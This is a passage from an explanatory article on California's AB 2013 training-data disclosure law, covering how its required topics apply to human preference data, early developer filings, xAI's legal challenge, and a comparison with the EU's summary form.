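California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets for any generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, how the developer processed them and when it collected them. Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system works. A company that adapts someone else's model with bought preference data may therefore have to post a summary too. The law sets no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it through its general unfair competition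 law.

Two topics bear directly on human feedback. Developers must describe "the types of labels used" in labelled datasets, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed their datasets. For preference data, a developer might therefore cover both topics by stating that the labels record which of two answers a person preferred and that it bought them, without saying who the people were or what instructions they followed.

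Even the question about buying can be interpreted in more than one way. A developer that buys finished rubrics has clearly bought a dataset, but one that pays a supplier for 10,000 hours of annotators' time and has them compare its own model's answers could argue that it bought labour and made the dataset itself. A developer that owns everything its supplier produces might also name itself as the owner and leave the supplier out.

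The first filings are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its publicly available systems together and uses the same clause about users, human trainers and researchers as the GPT-5.2 system card. On its training data page, Meta writes that labels "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". It also states that it bought or licensed some datasets but does not name a seller. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets that the company commissioned, which may include annotators' work.

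PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, without details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their filings on these two. That could make vague answers the norm. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the formatting of Anthropic's filing that a chatbot appears to have written all of it. If so, the company may have put little effort into the filing, though its contents could still be accurate.

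### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In January it asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case proceeds. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models.

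In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training-transparency law. PPC Land reports that he accepted that xAI could sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to its "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech.

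xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants the court to apply the strictest First Amendment test, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replies that the law requires only general facts about a product and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief on the state's side, which argues for a more relaxed test because the disclosures inform users and do not appear to burden xAI unduly.

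The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI, and developers still had to file. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and no court has made a final decision on the constitutional questions, so a win for xAI would only suspend enforcement against the company for now. xAI has posted its own filing, which describes its data in similarly broad groups.

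### What neither law asks about human feedback

| Detail | EU form | 2024 proposal | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Not for commissioned data | Owner or compiler of each dataset | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Amount of human feedback | No separate figure | Size of each dataset | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Kind of annotation | Narrative description | Methods and processes | Types of labels |
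| Recruitment criteria and task | No | Yes, for crowdsourcing | No |
| Reliability checks | No | Yes | No |
| Annotators' pay | No | No | No |
| How training treated disagreement | No | No | No |

Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 requires developers to disclose their annotation guidelines, how often annotators agreed, or tests of the reward model. A developer could therefore comply with both without revealing whether annotators rewarded accuracy or length.

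The argument against requiring more disclosure is that developers compete partly on these details. The Commission says its form is meant to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which is what annotation guidelines describe. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The timing of the EU summaries strengthens this argument. Developers must publish a summary at launch and, if they train the model further on new data, update it at least every six months where the content changes. If each update had to itemise human data, a rival could see, for example, that a developer had just added 20,000 rubrics from nurses, and start recruiting nurses itself.

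This objection is a weak reason not to disclose agreement rates. The Commission already protects the exact mix of training data by asking for broad ranges, and it could do the same for agreement rates. Developers might tick a box to report whether the agreement rate before any filtering was below 60 per cent, between 60 and 80, or above 80. They might tick another for the share of comparisons that more than one person had judged.

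The Commission can revise its form to ask for agreement rates, but it would have to explain how they help anyone exercise a right under EU law. It could cite researchers' freedom to study a model's limitations, though agreement rates are less directly linked to that freedom than a list of websites is to copyright. California is defending AB 2013 against xAI partly by arguing that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and it could not make that argument for a law that required developers to publish their annotation guidelines.
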